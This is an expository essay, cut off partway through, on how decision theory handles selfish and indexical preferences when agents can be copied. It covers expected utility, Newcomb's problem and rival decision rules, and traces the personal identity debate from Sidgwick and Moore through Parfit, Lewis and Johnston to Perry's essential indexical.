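# Selfishness and personal identity in decision theory

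## What decision rules assume about what an agent cares about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A decision rule determines a choice from what the agent believes and what it wants. Theorists have argued for decades about how the rule should do this, and have mostly taken the agent's wants as given. Selfishness means wanting more for oneself, regardless of what others get. It seems the easiest want to give a decision rule, and it works as long as "oneself" can refer to only one person.

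Suppose a machine will copy you tonight, and tomorrow two people will wake up remembering being you. One of them must then choose between a small good for itself and a larger good for the other. If you are selfish, you will probably hope tonight that the chooser picks the larger good, since you have no more reason to favor one than the other. But if the chooser is selfish in the same way, it will take the small one. This case comes from the discussion under Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), where it supports the claim that a selfish agent facing copying would want to become some other kind of agent. The conflict could be due to the agent's selfishness or to the rule it uses to choose. Much depends on how far a decision rule commits its user to particular aims.

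### Expected utility and its neutrality about aims

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly she prefers it. She multiplies each number by the probability that the act leads to that outcome, and adds up:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that she does A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella comes to 5, and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but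 leaving the umbrella comes to 4.4 and taking it to 4, so the walker should leave it. The utilities must therefore represent the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the distances between utilities can be derived from choices between lotteries. For example, a prize might go to you, your neighbour or nobody, with utility 1 for you if you win and 0 if nobody does. If 3/4 is the smallest chance of winning that you would accept in exchange for your neighbour's certain win, your neighbour's win has utility 3/4 for you. An egoist is indifferent between the neighbour winning and nobody winning, so the neighbour's win has utility 0 for the egoist.

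This requires four axioms about the agent's preferences. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to her (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not change which she prefers (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. None of the axioms concerns who gets the prize, and the egoist and the neighbourly person of the last paragraph both satisfy them.

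Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts, which he treats as functions from states of the world to outcomes. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, is related to independence. Under it, states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the comparison between them. Again, the axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are about, so a parent who would die for a child can maximise expected utility as strictly as a miser can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the belief that utility must ignore ethical considerations as a common misconception, and traces it to the prevalence of selfish preferences in economic models.

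*サヴェジ基礎論における「結果」の概念* (園 2009), a Japanese article on Savage's concept of a consequence, reads him as less neutral about what an agent cares about. It takes a consequence to be the ultimate recompense of an act, which the person who chose the act bears alone. On that reading, another person's good enters the theory only through how the chooser experiences it. Savage may well have thought of consequences this way, but his theorem doesn't require it, since the proof treats outcomes simply as elements of a set.

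The neutrality does have a price, and it falls due exactly where copying comes in. Savage requires that the ranking of outcomes not depend on which state is actual. "I drink lemonade this weekend" breaks the requirement for anyone who likes lemonade only in hot weather, and the standard remedy is to write the weather into the outcome. Apply this to the two people who wake after the copying. "The person in the left-hand room gets the good" is a fine thing or an indifferent thing to a selfish agent, depending on whether she is the person in the left-hand room. The remedy is to rewrite the outcome as "I get the good". But this puts the word "I" into the description of the world, and an ordinary complete description of a world has no place for it. (Philosophers have used centred worlds, possible worlds with a marked individual and time in them, to make room.)

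The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory describes a more general worry about rewriting outcomes. With enough freedom to redescribe them, any preferences can satisfy the axioms, so the axioms forbid nothing. Some theorists respond by restricting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept the result and treat expected utility as a way of organising a description of someone's beliefs and desires. For a selfish agent with a copy, the axioms cannot settle whether "I get it" and "my exact duplicate gets it" are different enough for a reasonable agent to care which happens.

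### Four rules and two boxes

Although the theory lets an agent have any aims, its examples nearly always pay the chooser in cash, partly for convenience. Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so an author who writes "$1,000" need not describe anyone's values. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in a footnote to *Functional Decision Theory* that their dollars stand for subjective utility, whatever the agent values. Using cash is harmless in many problems, including the most famous one, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

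An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility when the act itself is treated as evidence about the outcome. In the formula above, P_A(o) becomes the conditional probability of o given A. One-boxing is good evidence that B is full, so its expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected utility of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

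Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Nothing she does now can change what is in B, so she uses the same probability x that B is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000x, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000. Since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever x is, an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, and she usually finds B empty.

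Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put forward, is the rule of choosing as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is carried out. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure. The model and the agent are like two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working the same sum: if one gives a certain answer, so does the other. So the agent compares a world where the procedure outputs "one box", and B is probably full, with a world where it outputs "both", and B is probably empty. She takes one box. (If the predictor works by running a simulation of her, she may wonder whether she is the simulation, and an exchange of 2026 turned on whether a simulated self would care about the real one.)

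EDT and FDT arrive at the same dollar figures here, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An agent who follows EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An agent who follows FDT smokes, as does one who follows CDT, because the lesion contains no model of her decision procedure and so does not depend on the procedure's output.

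Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule of following the policy that looked best before any observation was made. A policy assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing looks far better than two-boxing as a policy before the predictor does anything, so the agent takes one box. Wei Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists Newcomb's problem among several that UDT seemed to solve at once, and treats FDT as a variant of UDT. In the standard version of the problem, the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses, so UDT and FDT recommend the same act.

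Defenders of CDT reply that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality, much as someone could reward people who always pick the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for the predicted act, however the agent reasons her way to it. I doubt that this persuades a convinced two-boxer, who agrees that one-boxers end up richer but claims that the agent in front of the boxes cannot make herself richer by leaving $1,000 behind.

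Selfishness plays no part in the dispute over the two boxes, which is the same for an agent who will give every dollar to famine relief. It does matter in another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. Each chooses alone whether to cooperate or defect, knowing that the other reasons the same way. The upper half of the table shows the payoffs Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent, and the lower half adds the twin's money to hers.

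| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates: agent's money | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects: agent's money | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent cooperates: both together | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects: both together | $1,001,000 | $2,000 |

An agent who follows CDT and wants money for herself defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more in either column. One who follows FDT cooperates, reasoning that her twin's choice will match hers and that she would be "personally better off" with $1,000,000 than with $1,000. The lower half of the table applies to an agent who counts her twin's money equally with her own. Cooperating is better for her in both columns, so she cooperates under CDT too, and the two rules no longer disagree about this case.

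The dollars in the original problem are supposed to be utilities, which already include everything the agent cares about, so an impartial agent faces a different problem. The original problem therefore assumes that each twin wants something she would express with the word "me". Otherwise, since the twins have the same psychology, the outcome that is best for one could not be worst for the other.

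### Whose good counts

Indexical selfishness means caring about whoever "I" turns out to be at the moment of choice, so two exact copies have conflicting aims. If there is one bar of chocolate for two copies, each thinks "I want to have it" for the same reasons, but each wants a different person to get it.

An agent is selfish towards a fixed person when it cares about one individual, identified by a description that does not change as the agent learns more. Suppose that before the copying, the agent decided to care about the person who will wake in the left-hand room. Then both copies want the left-hand copy to have the chocolate, even though the right-hand copy goes without. A commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that caring about a particular individual is closer to what people usually mean by selfishness, and points out that the agent need not be that individual.

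Impartial values give equal weight to everyone affected, including copies of the agent. Both copies want the chocolate to go to whichever of them is hungrier.

In ordinary life nobody can tell the first two apart, because "I" and any correct description of me pick out the same person. So it is hard to know which of them people have. Dai thinks that humans do seem to care about themselves more than others, and that this needs explaining, since no one starts life with a detailed self-description in the brain. One reply in the same discussion is that a pointer can replace the description, as a file offset stored on a computer finds the right data as long as it stays on that computer. The analogy is a good one, but an offset moved to another machine finds different data. In the same way, the pointer in a copied brain picks out the copy, which is indexical selfishness again.

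The four rules treat the three kinds of value differently. CDT and EDT need only a utility for each outcome, and "I get the chocolate" can be an outcome. UDT is stricter because its utility function ranks whole worlds, and a world in which the left-hand copy eats the chocolate is the same world whichever copy is deciding. Dai acknowledges that UDT deals with indexical values by implicitly assuming that the agent has none, and adds that humans seemingly do have them. So not every rule that uses expected utility keeps the neutrality of the expected utility axioms.

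### What "incoherent" can mean

Critics often call selfishness, or one of these rules, incoherent. They may mean any of four things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Some critics object that a decision rule gives no definite advice. EDT needs the probability of an outcome given an act, which is the ratio P(A and o)/P(A). Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone who is still deliberating should not assign probabilities to her own acts, and without them the ratio is undefined. Even if she may assign them, an agent already certain that she will two-box gives one-boxing probability zero, so the ratio for one-boxing is zero over zero. Armstrong (2011), writing about choice when one may be any of several agents, mentions in a footnote that others have argued EDT is undefined. An agent following the newer rules may have to consider what would be true if a fixed mathematical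 function had a different output, and Dai lists the definition of such suppositions as an open problem. I would call a rule with this kind of gap unfinished rather than inconsistent.

A different complaint is that an agent's preferences at a single moment break the axioms. The standard example is due to Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so the independence axiom rules out holding both preferences. At any given moment, though, each indexically selfish copy can put its own good first and still satisfy the axioms.

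The copying case most directly shows a preference reversal: an earlier self wants a later choice to go one way, and the later self, reasoning by the same rule, wants it to go the other way. This can also happen without copies. An agent who follows CDT would want to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes a prediction, and would want to take both boxes afterwards, even though she values money the same throughout. She lacks reflective consistency, which an agent has if, by its own lights, it would not want to replace its decision rule or its values. Dai criticizes indexical values for lacking reflective consistency. A commenter on Dai's post compares the disagreement between copies to the disagreement between a person's present and future selves over how much to discount the future, and expects rational agents to resolve both by negotiating.

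Decision theorists have two main ways of handling a preference reversal that the agent foresees. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will later want and plans around it, like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to stay with the sirens. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, an approach that resembles UDT. The usual objection to resolute choice is that if an agent acts against everything she now prefers, for the sake of a plan she no longer prefers, it makes no sense to call those her preferences. If she values keeping to plans, her present preferences already include that value.

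The most damaging charge against an agent who breaches the axioms is that someone can lead her into a sure loss, an outcome certain to be worse by her own standards than another she could have had. Suppose she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. These preferences breach the axioms and lead directly to a sure loss. If she starts with A, she will trade it for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back. She ends up with what she began with, minus the fee, and the trader can repeat the process.

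A preference reversal can also lead to a sure loss. Ulysses gets home humiliated, when a Ulysses with steadier preferences would have got home with his dignity. With copies, it is harder to say who has lost. Tonight you might pay to bind tomorrow's chooser to the larger good, a result that someone whose values did not reverse would get for free. Judged by your preferences tonight, the fee is a sure loss, but the chooser would say she lost by being bound, because otherwise she would have had her small good. We can show that a single agent loses here only if we treat you and the two people who wake as one agent with one set of interests, and no axiom of expected utility provides that assumption.

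## 1874 to 1984: why a person should care about their own future

People usually treat one person over the course of a week as a single agent with a single set of interests. If you skip a dinner out on Monday to afford a better one on Saturday, most people would call you prudent, without asking whether your Monday self has lost something to somebody else. The axioms of expected utility don't justify this assumption any more than they justify the one about copies. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, noticed that moral philosophers had not justified it either.

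In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Sidgwick compared egoism, the view that each of us ought to pursue our own greatest happiness, with utilitarianism, the view that we ought to pursue everyone's. Egoists ask why they should give up their own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick answered that if this question is fair, it is also fair to ask why an egoist should give up a pleasure today for a greater one of his own later. He thought this second question was awkward for followers of David Hume, who treat a person as a series of connected feelings and the permanent "I" as a fiction. If they are right, it is unclear why one part of the series should care about another part any more than about some other series.

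Sidgwick raised the question but dropped it, on the ground that common sense sees no need to give people reasons for pursuing their own interests. Pressing it could have weakened his case for egoism, which he believed was as justified as utilitarianism, though the two sometimes conflicted. That case relied on the claim, quoted in Skelton's *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (2019), that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and so each person has a concern with their own existence that they don't have with anyone else's. A Humean would resist this claim. Skelton finds it hard to take seriously as an argument for egoism, since most of egoism's opponents also believe that people are separate.

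### Moore's charge of contradiction

G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, went further and argued in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that egoism contradicts itself. He objected to the phrase "my own good". A pleasure can be mine, and so can the possession of a thing, but Moore denied that goodness can be mine. If it is good that I have the pleasure, then it is good absolutely, and everyone else has as much reason to bring it about as I have. Egoism holds that each person ought to aim only at their own happiness. For Moore, this implies that each person's happiness is the only good thing there is, which cannot be true of more than one person's happiness.

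Sidgwick held that an egoist who says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end has not claimed that it is good from the point of view of the universe. So nobody can prove to him that the difference between his happiness and another's is not all-important for him. Moore replied that "for him" adds nothing. It might mean that the happiness will belong to him alone, that pursuing it is his best way of serving the universal good, that he desires it, or that it is fitting for him to aim at it. On every reading, Moore thought, either the happiness is part of the universal good or the egoist has no reason to pursue it.

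Skelton judges that Moore's argument fails, and this seems right. The egoist can drop the word "good" and say that he has a reason to pursue whatever would make him happy. Or he can keep the word and say that his happiness is good from his point of view. Two chess players can each have a reason to win although they can't both win, and a spectator can say so without contradiction. In his later book *Ethics*, Moore himself granted that nobody can prove the egoist wrong, and claimed only that the egoist's mistake is self-evident.

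Decision theory already works in the way Moore thought impossible. Each agent has her own utility function, and the formula for expected utility has no term for absolute goodness. So the two copies who each want the only bar of chocolate need not believe anything contradictory.

The reply to Moore creates a problem for the egoist, though. If a reason can hold for one person and not for another, perhaps it can also hold for a person today and not for the same person next year. The egoist then needs some special link between a person now and that person later. A century after Sidgwick, philosophers began to ask what that link consists of.

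### What a person's continued existence consists of

In *Personal Identity*, Derek Parfit (1971) argued against the belief that the question "Will that future person be me?" must always have an answer. He also rejected the belief that we must answer it before we can settle important questions, such as whether someone survives. He thought that believing identity has a special nature makes people find self-interest more rationally compelling than any moral principle.

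His alternative is reductionism about persons, which *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) defines as the view that a person's identity over time just consists in certain more particular facts, which we can describe without presupposing that identity. For example, a club might stop meeting, and some years later a few of its members might start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule or law settles whether it is the same club, the question has no answer, even though we may know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty, and he thinks that "Am I about to die?" could be empty in the same way.

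Reductionists disagree about which facts make up identity. On a physical criterion, identity consists in the continued existence of enough of the brain, and on a psychological criterion, in the right kind of continuity of memory, intention and character. Some non-reductionists believe that a person is a separate entity, such as a soul. Others deny this but hold that identity is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones.

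Bishop Butler objected that memory can't help to make up personal identity because it presupposes identity, since I can remember only my own experiences. Parfit therefore defines a wider concept, quasi-memory. You quasi-remember an experience if you seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and your apparent memory depends on that experience in the way a normal memory would. That person need not be you. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul has kept the newspaper that reported it. She should conclude that she is quasi-remembering what Paul saw.

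### Dividing a person

Parfit takes his main case, fission, from David Wiggins. If surgeons moved your whole brain into another body, most people would agree that you went with it. People have also survived the destruction of half their brain, so you could presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. In fission, surgeons transplant both halves, each into a different body. Both people who wake have your character and seem to remember your life.

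Parfit considers three possible answers and finds a difficulty with each. The first is that you don't survive, but you would have survived if just one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. The second is that you are one of the two people, but they are exactly alike, so nothing could make you this one rather than that one. The third is that you survive as both, as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit takes this idea seriously, and imagines dividing his mind in a maths exam to work on a problem in two ways at once, then reuniting it to copy out the better answer. But the two people could live on opposite sides of the world and fail to recognize each other if they met, and it would then be very hard to deny that they are two.

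Parfit concludes that you are neither of the two people who result from fission, and that this doesn't matter. Your relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, because if only one of them existed, you would have survived as that person. Regarding fission as death is like regarding a drug that doubles your remaining years as death, except that after fission the extra years run side by side. But a thing can be identical only to itself, so identity can't be what matters. Parfit calls what does matter Relation R, which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause.

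*Parfit on Division*, a critical reconstruction of the argument, points out that a reductionist doesn't have to say you are neither person. A reductionist can leave your fate indeterminate, and Parfit offers no argument against doing so. (The paper also separates some things "what matters" could mean, including whom it is rational to feel egoistic concern for and whose pains one can properly anticipate.) The objection to Parfit's description of the case is fair, but it does little to restore the importance of identity. If your fate is indeterminate, we could decide to call one of the two people you, but it would be very odd if whether you should dread the operation depended on that decision.

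A better objection is that multiplication might be unwelcome in itself. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), credits this thought to Michael Woods and accepts that fission may not be quite as good as ordinary survival. But he denies that it amounts to death, just as being married twice may not be as good as being married once but is not the same as being single.

### The Branch Line and the Combined Spectrum

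In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, from *Reasons and Persons*, a scanner records every cell of your body and a replica wakes up on Mars, but you remain alive on Earth. You have only days to live, while your replica will live for another forty years. If identity is what matters, your situation is nearly as bad as ordinary death, but if Relation R with any cause is what matters, it is about as good as ordinary survival.

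Most people find this harder to accept than the conclusion about fission, because the person on Earth seems so clearly to be the original. Judith Jarvis Thomson used the case against the psychological criterion. Parfit's version of that criterion stops applying when continuity branches, so it implies that neither the woman who walks out of the scanner nor the woman on Mars is the woman who walked in, even though the woman who walks out has kept the same brain and body throughout. The criterion looks wrong here, but Parfit can give it up and still claim that the replica's forty years are worth having.

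The days after scanning raise a different problem for Parfit, because the replica inherits nothing from them. He compares them to the last waking period before a sleeping pill that wipes out recent memories takes effect, a loss few people regard as a small death. The comparison works for an overlap of an hour or so, but it would work much less well if the two lives had overlapped for ten years.

In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of your cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. At one end they replace nothing and you wake up, while at the other they replace everything and the person who wakes is like Garbo in body and mind and has no connection with you. Neighboring cases differ by only a few cells. So either there is a sharp line where your survival depends on those few cells, or in some middle cases it is neither true nor false that the person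 who wakes is you. Parfit thinks that we could believe in the sharp line only if we were separately existing entities, and that we have no reason to believe we are.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm would have accepted that there is a definite answer in every case. He thought it clear that, before a division, "Will I be Lefty?" has a yes or no answer even if all our usual criteria break down. This view is consistent and has strong intuitions behind it, but it makes personal identity depend on something that no examination of the brain, body or memories could detect.

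### Lewis's two overlapping persons

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that mental continuity and connectedness are what matter. In *Survival and Identity* (1976) he tried to show that this is compatible with the common-sense view that identity is what matters. On his view a person is made up of stages, each of which is the person during some period. A fission case has one stage before the division, the trunk, and two after it, the left and right branches. Lewis says that there were two people all along. Lefty consists of the trunk and the left branch, and Righty consists of the trunk and the right branch. They shared the trunk, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they separate, so nobody could tell them apart before the division.

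This seems to avoid Parfit's argument, because whenever Relation R holds between two stages, some person has both of them. Relation R links the trunk to each branch, and in each case the two are stages of one person.

Parfit answered that the survivor may be the wrong person. Suppose that the left branch dies on the operating table and the right branch lives to be ninety. If Relation R is what matters, Lefty had everything that matters before the operation, because his stage at that time was fully R-related to the right branch. But if identity is what matters, Lefty has lost everything, because the right branch is not part of him. Lewis's two claims agree only if every stage that is R-related to a stage of Lefty is also a stage of Lefty, which is false in fission. Parfit also objected that Lewis's account counts an ordinary person as two people because of an operation that has not happened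 yet, which is like claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

In a 1983 postscript, Lewis replied that Lefty can't have a wish of his own before the division. Lefty and Righty share the stage that does the wishing, so the wish has to be plural, such as "let us survive". This could mean that at least one of them should survive or that both should. The reply keeps Lewis's account consistent, but a theory of selfish choice needs to allow a person, before a division, to be selfish on behalf of just one of the resulting people. On Lewis's view, he can do this only if he can already pick that person out by a description.

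### The case against the Self-interest Theory

Fission shows at most that what matters can branch. Parfit cared more about another difference, which is that identity is all or nothing, while psychological connectedness, a part of Relation R, comes in degrees. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that someone later carries out. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. You may be continuous with the person you will be in forty years and still share few of that person's memories, plans or tastes.

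This allowed Parfit to attack the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is rational for each person to do what is best for themselves over their whole life. He set it between two rivals. In the table, "biased rationality" is his 1971 name for the principle that one should do whatever will best achieve what one actually wants.

| Principle | Other people's interests | One's own later interests |
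|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Count equally | Count equally |
| Self-interest Theory | Count only if they affect one's own | Count equally |
| Biased rationality | Count as far as one now cares | Count as far as one now cares |

The middle row is partial between people and impartial between times, the combination that Sidgwick questioned. Thomas Nagel responded to the same tension by arguing for the top row, on the grounds that the present is only one time among others and each of us is only one person among others. Parfit claimed here that the middle position has no force of its own, without choosing between the top and bottom rows. If a man doesn't care about what will happen to him in the distant future, defenders of self-interest tell him that all the parts of his future are equally his. Parfit called this true but superficial. All of a man's compatriots are equally his compatriots,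 but that is not a good argument for nationalism.

By 1976 he had a more careful version. Someone might care less about her distant future because less of what she is now will survive until then. If what matters holds to a lesser degree, Parfit argued, it can't be irrational to care less. He did not defend caring less simply because the future is distant, as many people do. Saving for old age would still be just as much in her self-interest, which by definition gives all parts of a life equal weight. But he claimed that self-interest is less important than theories of rationality had supposed, and in a note he wondered whether neglecting one's later selves should count as a moral failing rather than irrational.

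The same paper notes that decision theory and much of economics already use an idea of rationality tied to the agent at the time of acting, though with a different justification. Parfit's discount can lead to preference reversals. Suppose you give a benefit one year away 0.6 of its full weight and a benefit two years away 0.5, in line with how much of you will remain. A benefit worth 100 next year then counts for 60, and one worth 130 the year after counts for 65, so you plan to wait. A year later, the 100 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 130 counts for 78. If your weights still follow the same pattern, you take the 100. Had the weights shrunk by the same factor each year, from 0.6 to 0.36, your ranking would have stayed the same. But people don't change at a constant rate, so the discount can make a person's plans conflict with her later choices even when no one is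 copied.

*Reasons and Persons* separates two conclusions that reductionism might support. The Extreme Claim is that, if reductionism is true, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. The Moderate Claim is that Relation R gives us a reason for special concern, though perhaps a weaker one as connectedness fades. Parfit thought that both claims were defensible and that he had proved neither. His argument about discounting needs only the premise that what matters comes in degrees, so it does not depend on the Extreme Claim.

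Neither claim removes the conflict between copies. Before a division, someone who follows the Moderate Claim has equal reason to care about both resulting people. Afterwards, the relation doesn't connect those two people to each other. In a 1971 footnote, Parfit specifies that the chain of continuity must run in one direction of time, so it can't go back from one copy to the original and then forward to the other. Each copy therefore has special reason to care about its own future but not about the other's, so the preference reversal in the copying case remains.

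Parfit came close to saying this himself. Before dividing, he wrote, a man might intend that one of the resulting people will continue his career and that the other will try something new. But a man torn between duty and desire can't solve his problem by assigning duty to one and desire to the other, because the one with the duty will face the same dilemma. (Philosophers returned in 2010 to 2015 to whether rationality itself depends on being the same person over time.)

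### Self-concern without a deep fact

Some philosophers accept much of what Parfit says about persons but deny that it has all the consequences he claims. Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, disputes the practical implications Parfit draws from reductionism. The most direct reply to the argument about self-concern came from Mark Johnston, in *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997). Johnston agrees that there are no souls or other separately existing selves, but denies that ordinary self-concern ever rested on a belief in them. In his view, people care about themselves, their friends and their families as part of a pattern of concern that needs no metaphysical support, so the absence of such selves doesn't undermine it.

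Parfit's reasoning seems to rely on the principle that if one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter. On his view, identity just consists in physical and psychological continuity, so any importance must belong to the continuity. Johnston objects that if materialism is true, this principle implies that nothing matters. Pain and friendship would just consist in arrangements of particles, and those arrangements don't seem to matter in themselves. It is better to say that the particles matter because of what they make up. If so, continuity may matter because it makes up a person's survival.

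Johnston allows that it would be reasonable to extend self-concern to both people who result from fission, because our concern is not designed for such a case and this is the natural way to extend it. One strange exception doesn't show that identity is unimportant in the cases that actually occur. This seems right as a defense of ordinary prudence, but it works less well for an agent that is routinely copied, since fission would be its usual case.

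### From materialism to the irrationality of selfishness

A shorter argument is tempting: materialism is true, so personal identity is ill-defined, so selfishness is irrational. Written out, it needs several more premises.

1. Materialism is true, and no objects or events are purely mental.
2. If materialism is true, identity over time just consists in physical and psychological facts.
3. If identity consists in such facts, then in some possible cases there is no answer to whether a future person will be me.
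4. If there are such cases, identity is too ill-defined to give anyone a reason for special concern about their own future.
5. If nobody has such a reason, special concern for oneself is irrational.

Materialism alone does not establish reductionism. Parfit describes a view on which a person is a separately existing physical entity of a kind that physics has not yet recognized, and another on which a person is not a separately existing entity but identity is still a further fact. Materialism rules out neither view, so he has to argue against both. Materialism also does not favor a bodily criterion of identity over a psychological one. A materialist can accept the psychological criterion and believe that a replica of her on Mars would be her.

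A reductionist can also insist that the question always has an answer. According to Timothy Williamson and other epistemicists about vagueness, even a word like "heap" has a sharp boundary, which nobody can locate. If so, one case in the Combined Spectrum is the last one in which you survive. Parfit considers it indefensible to deny that there are separate selves while holding that identity is always determinate, but epistemicists accept equally surprising boundaries for all other vague words.

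The step to special concern is the weakest. Parfit himself says that questions about identity have definite answers in almost every actual case. Vagueness in some cases is compatible with this, just as a capital can be plainly inside a nation whose borders are disputed. Even if identity were too vague to support any special concern, Relation R might support it, as the Moderate Claim allows. Johnston would deny that the concern needs support at all. If copying machines were in daily use, hard cases would no longer be rare, but after a clean division Relation R would still hold at full strength between the original person and each copy.

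Even the Extreme Claim does not imply that special concern for one's own future is irrational, because having no special reason to care about something is different from having a reason not to care. Under both expected utility theory and biased rationality, someone who cares most about her own future acts rationally when she serves it. The arguments from reductionism weaken the charge that people who neglect their distant futures are irrational, but they do little to show that selfish people are irrational.

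### Do beliefs about the self change what people do?

Parfit hoped that giving up false beliefs about identity would weaken egoism and the fear of death. This is partly a psychological prediction, and psychologists have studied it for both egoism and the fear of death.

Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky, in *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), tested whether people are less patient when they expect to change. In one experiment, college seniors close to graduation read a short passage saying either that the traits that make a person who they are tend to change greatly around graduation or that these traits are already fixed. The students then chose between a smaller gift certificate soon and a larger one after a long wait. Those who had read about change were less willing to wait. Because the experimenters assigned the passages, the result suggests that the belief affects the choice. But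 Shane Frederick reported in *Time Preference and Personal Identity* (2003) that how similar people expected to be to their future selves did not predict how steeply they discounted future rewards. Feeling connected to one's future self may influence patience mainly when something draws attention to that connection.

Shaun Nichols and colleagues studied people who deny a lasting self as a matter of doctrine. *Death and the Self* (2018) compares Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The researchers predicted that the monastics, who denied most strongly that the self continues over time, would fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monastics reported more fear of death than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life of their own to extend someone else's.

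This result counts against Parfit's hope, though the study can't separate the effect of the doctrine from the effects of other differences between a monastery and an American town. The monastics may also have accepted the denial of self intellectually without it changing their emotions, and people with decades of meditation practice might answer differently. Still, sincerely denying the self doesn't seem to be enough to make a person less attached to it.

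Philosophers are divided too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that you die if a teletransporter rebuilds you from new matter, and about 35% the view that you survive. Survival was slightly ahead in the 2009 survey, at about 36% to 31%, although that survey polled a narrower group of departments. In 2020, about 44% favored a psychological view of what personal identity consists in, 19% a biological view and 15% a further fact. The teletransporter question was only about whether the same person steps out at the other end, not whether that matters, so someone who answered "death" could still agree with Parfit that the trip is about as good as taking the train.

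## 1979 to 2004: first-person beliefs and desires

A selfish desire usually contains "I" or "me". In 1979, the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis argued that no description can replace that word without changing the desire. If one could, two exact copies of a person would use the same description and want the same person to benefit, so indexical selfishness would just be selfishness towards a fixed person.

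### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap of the counter. When he realized that he was the shopper, he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe something new, which he would have put as "I am making a mess".

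If "I" is replaced with a name, the belief no longer explains why Perry stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings "I" back. A description has the same problem. If he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not even fit him, because he might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P, yet he would still be right that he was making a mess. Thinking of the right man isn't enough either. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror without recognizing himself, he could have thought "he is making a mess", and he would have sped up to catch the man he saw.

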